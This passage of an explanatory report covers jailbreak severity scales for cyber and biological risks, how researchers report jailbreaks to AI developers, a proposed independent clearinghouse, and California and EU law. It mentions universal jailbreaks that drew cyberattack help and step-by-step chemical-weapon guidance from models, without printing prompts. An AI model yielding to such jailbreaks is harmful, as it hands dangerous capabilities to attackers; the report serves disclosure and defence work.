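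Assessors can use their judgement to raise the provisional level, but never to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one extremely dangerous flaw, if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another weakness.

Capability gain also depends on the date, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example illustrates. In the draft, two hypothetical jailbreaks that lead a model to the vulnerability in December 2021 both rate above CJS-0. A third that leads a model to the same vulnerability today rates only CJS-0, because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

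By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. If officials believed it gave attackers even a small advantage, the other three scores would count, and its simplicity would raise its rating. The scale would have focused the dispute on something both sides could test, though it would not have settled it. A universal jailbreak would score much higher for breadth. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August somebody had found one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

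The rule against lowering a score stops a company from explaining away a bad result afterwards, but someone still has to choose the four scores, and a developer that wanted a low rating could decide that the capability gain was zero. Outsiders could challenge that if they had access to the jailbreak, which they usually don't.

The July draft is no longer the only proposal. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak's capability gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

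### What a biological scale would have to change

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking developers to create shared scales for other catastrophic risks, and no developer is known to have published a biological version. The same four axes could work, but the scoring would have to change.

**Capability gain** would be much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could check the Amazon findings by giving the same code to other models, and anyone can run an exploit to see whether it works. Testing biological advice takes a laboratory, and participants in the largest public trial had eight weeks to complete their tasks. Assessors would have to rely mostly on experts' opinions of written answers, but models' success on written questions has poorly predicted how much they help beginners in the laboratory.

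Jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts get the highest CJS score for capability gain. A biological scale would need to give more weight to novices, because developers' safeguards are largely meant to stop people with basic training from making known weapons. It might need separate scores for novices and experts.

A measure of **breadth** would have to cover the steps of a project as well as the number of targets. A jailbreak that worked for only one pathogen would look narrow on a scale that counted only pathogens, but it could still be very dangerous if it worked at every step from planning to production.

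**Ease of weaponisation** would need two scores, one for how hard the jailbreak is to use and one for how hard it is to make a weapon with the model's output. In a cyberattack, the output may already be most of the attack. In biology, someone might get the answer in a minute but need months to use it.

The Log4Shell reasoning also fits biology less well. Once a software flaw is public, companies can repair their systems, so the information becomes much less useful to attackers, but no similar repair can make a population immune to a newly published pathogen. If dangerous facts are public but scattered through specialist literature, a model that assembles them correctly may still give a novice a real advantage.

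Finally, a biological scale would be hard to publish in full. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and suggest drawing on existing work such as SecureBio's test of biology refusals. But an attacker could learn which kinds of help matter most from worked examples like those in the CJS draft. The developers would probably have to publish the general rules and share the examples only with vetted assessors.

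### What happens to a researcher's report

Someone who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons has few places to report it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, among the leading developers only Anthropic and OpenAI have concrete routes for such reports, and both are bug bounties. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria the company doesn't publish.

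Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty in May 2025 to test its new classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Its current program takes applications all year. Participants may reveal that the program exists, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that participants need the company's express consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

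The rules for cyber jailbreaks are much looser. After the recall, Anthropic opened a scheme for Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. It pays nothing, but researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic did this because of outside pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more serious. A better reason to treat the two subjects differently is that the details of a biological jailbreak may stay dangerous after the developer has blocked it. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

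Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

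Reporting a jailbreak can also create legal risk. Searching for one usually means asking for forbidden content, which breaks the developer's terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against researchers who report ordinary security flaws, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks. Developers also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

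Even well-connected testers don't always get the changes they want. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests unreleased models for several developers. Gleave says that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. FAR.AI is a party to these disputes, but the companies have a clear incentive to play down its findings, since each wants to say that its model withstood outside testing.

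A jailbreak that works on several companies' models causes the most trouble. An outside researcher can't report it to all of them in one place, and a non-disclosure agreement with the first company may forbid telling the second. The developers can privately share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, whose models have done badly in outside tests, aren't members.

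### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each company could make immediately. Non-disclosure agreements would cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set time has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies. Developers would accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

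In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would check who the researcher was, grade the finding, tell every affected company at the same time and keep the details secret while the companies worked on a fix. Afterwards it would pay the researcher from a fund financed by the developers and publish how long each company took to fix the problem.

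Software security has worked roughly this way since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same system, though it still depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

The comparison with software is limited because software flaws can usually be fixed for good, while a developer that blocks one jailbreak may soon face a variation of it. Delaying publication also would not protect downloaded copies of open-weight models. Transluce, an independent evaluator, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers private advance notice of the most serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, if a feasible fix exists and other conditions are met.

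A clearinghouse would also be a tempting target because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, so it would need strong security and strict limits on who could read the reports. Even so, it would remove the worst feature of the present system, which is that one company can fix a jailbreak while its competitors remain vulnerable without knowing it.

### What the law requires

Two laws in force come close to requiring companies to report or repair jailbreaks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines those incidents mainly by the resulting harm, such as deaths or injuries, so a company that finds a jailbreak and blocks it before anyone gets hurt would normally not have to report it.

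The European Union's AI Act places wider duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident again means actual harm, but the duty to reduce risks gives regulators grounds to demand that a company fix a dangerous jailbreak. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine these developers and order them to restrict or recall a model. These powers come from a law written for AI, unlike those behind the US export-control order.

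Neither law requires a company to warn competitors whose models have the same weakness.
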